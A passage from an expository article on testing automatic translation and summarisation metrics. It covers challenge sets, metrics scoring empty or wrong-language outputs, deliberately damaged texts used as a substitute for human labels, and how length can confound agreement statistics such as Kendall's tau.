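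These figures measure a weakness under the worst conditions, which a metric seldom meets in use. Suppose a metric orders 80% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 10% of those in which the worse translation is closer to the reference. If such pairs make up 2% of the real data, they lower its accuracy by 1.4 points and its tau by 0.03. If they make up 30%, they lower its accuracy by 21 points. A challenge set doesn't show how common such pairs are in real data, so its results need to be reported with tau on natural outputs. Moghe and colleagues themselves advise against drawing conclusions from ACES's single weighted total.

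Counting ties as errors also affects tau. In 2023, GEMBA-MQM, the GPT-4 metric that marks errors, had a tau of only 0.04 on additions and 0.28 on omissions. But when Moghe and colleagues averaged the difference between its scores for the good and the incorrect translation, it had the largest gaps of any metric they compared on most kinds of error. It probably gave tied scores to many pairs and very different scores to the rest.

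### Empty outputs and the wrong language

Some edits are so drastic that no human needs to label the result. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested WMT's 2025 metrics on a set of such cases, mostly for Japanese-to-Chinese translation. In one test, the source and reference were empty but the output wasn't. The 40 outputs ranged from a single punctuation mark to a full passage. All are worthless as translations, so any rise in score with length is due to length alone.

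One metric, mr7.2.1, gave all 40 outputs its lowest score. Another, rankedCOMET, gave longer outputs lower scores, which is defensible, since more invented text is arguably worse. Polycand-2 and UvA-MT gave longer outputs higher scores, and some full passages scored in the middle of the range that real WMT translations had received. Neither of these two metrics uses the reference, but both received the empty source as input.

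Knowles and colleagues also varied the language while keeping the meaning the same. For 18 segments where the task called for Chinese, they compared an output entirely in English with one that mixed English and Chinese. MetricX-25 scored the English output higher in 16 cases, and CometKiwi and UvA-MT each did so in 17. The other three entries, mr7.2.1, Polycand-2 and rankedCOMET, scored the mixed output higher in 17 or all 18 cases. These results suggest that several strong metrics score meaning with little regard to the output's language.

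A third test used 20 English sentences, each in British and American spelling with nothing else changed, so the correct result was a tie. Polycand-2 preferred the American version 16 times and the British one four times. A fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided in favour of the American version about 0.6% of the time. Telling the metrics which variety the task required made no difference. These are pilot studies with 18 and 20 segments, and Knowles and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from them, but any metric developer could repeat them in an afternoon.

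### Damaging good texts on purpose

If edits can reveal a metric's faults, they might also replace the human labels altogether. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tried this:

1. Take reference texts and prompt a language model to rewrite each at a given level of damage, from 0 (a paraphrase with the same meaning) to 5 (severe invention).
2. Score the rewritten texts with each metric, and correlate the scores with the damage levels, reversed so that less damage counts as better.
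3. Rank the metrics by that correlation, and compare the ranking with the one that human labels give.

Eigler and colleagues ran the method on 28 versions of seven metrics. For questions in Czech about local knowledge, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the language model and the prompt. For English-to-Czech translation, it was 0.28 to 0.49. They think the translation correlation is lower because English–Czech systems are now so uniformly good that human labels barely separate the metrics.

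Eigler and colleagues trace part of the high correlation on Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, 0.79 to 0.95 (0.66 to 0.83 with Kendall's tau), to a fault in a tokeniser, the component that splits a text into words. ROUGE's default tokeniser discards Cyrillic letters, so ROUGE failed on Ukrainian whether the outputs were real or damaged. The rankings therefore placed ROUGE low for a reason unrelated to any judgement of quality.

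If ROUGE's four versions came last in both rankings, their comparisons with the other 24 versions would make up 96 of the 378 pairs, all concordant. Those pairs alone would give a tau of about 0.25 if the rest were ordered at random. Removing the four versions would lower tau from 0.77 to about 0.69. On these assumptions, the fault inflated tau, but most of the agreement remains without it. As with weak systems in a test, the check is to remove the broken items and recompute tau.

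The damaged texts differ from real outputs in more than quality. In the question-answering results for Czech, BLEU with single words had a correlation of 0.48 with human judgements but between −0.10 and 0.13 with the damage levels. A paraphrase at level 0 may share few words with the reference and so get a low BLEU score, whereas real correct answers often repeat the reference's wording. The prompts also don't fix the length of the rewritten text. If heavily damaged texts tend to be longer, a metric that gives long texts low scores will look good. Users of the method should first compute tau between damage level and length, as with human labels.

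Circularity is another concern, because a metric built on the same language model that damaged the texts might detect that model's output. None of the metrics in the study shared a model with the generators. The method also needs some human labels before anyone can trust it on a new task.

### When the property is part of quality

Controlling for a property is a mistake if it reflects something that readers value. Correlations alone can't show whether it does, as two invented cases illustrate. In the first, raters and a metric both reward wordiness and agree about nothing else. Each correlates at 0.8 with wordiness, and word count correlates at 0.9 with it. In the second, raters and the metric both correctly reward completeness, and complete summaries need more words. The correlations are the same as in the first case, with completeness in place of wordiness.

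In both cases, a researcher sees a tau of 0.44 between the metric and humans, a tau of 0.51 between each of them and length, and a partial tau of 0.24. In the first case, the true agreement about quality is zero, so 0.24 is too high. In the second, the full 0.44 is real, and adjusting for length has removed almost half of it. Matching on length would remove even more.

To separate a length confound from real agreement, one can pad a summary with sentences that add nothing, show the original and padded versions to different raters, and compare the scores. One can then lengthen the summary with content from the article that it had left out. If raters value content rather than length, they would reward the added content but not the padding. The metric should go through the same test.

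| Do raters score the padded version higher? | Does the metric? | What follows for tau |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Length stands in for content, so leave tau unadjusted |
| No | Yes | The metric rewards length itself, and matched pairs will show its real skill |
| Yes | Yes | Both follow length, and tau overstates the metric |
| Yes | No | The labels follow length, and tau understates the metric |

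Some of this evidence already exists for translation. The professional annotators in *Penalizing Length* judged translations of slightly different lengths equal in 95% of pairs, which points to the first two rows. For the American school essays, word count agreed with the human scores better than most models did, but there is no set of padded essays to help show whether graders reward length itself or better writers have more to say.

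If raters do reward padding, people who have to use the text can help show whether that preference is justified, for example by answering questions about an article after reading only its summary. If padded summaries don't help them answer more questions, the preference for length was a bias in the ratings. The answer can also depend on the reader. Knowles and colleagues leave open how a metric should score text that mixes two languages, because a bilingual reader may find it perfectly clear and a reader with only one of the languages may not. No single adjustment is correct for such a property, so the human labels need to come from the text's intended readers.
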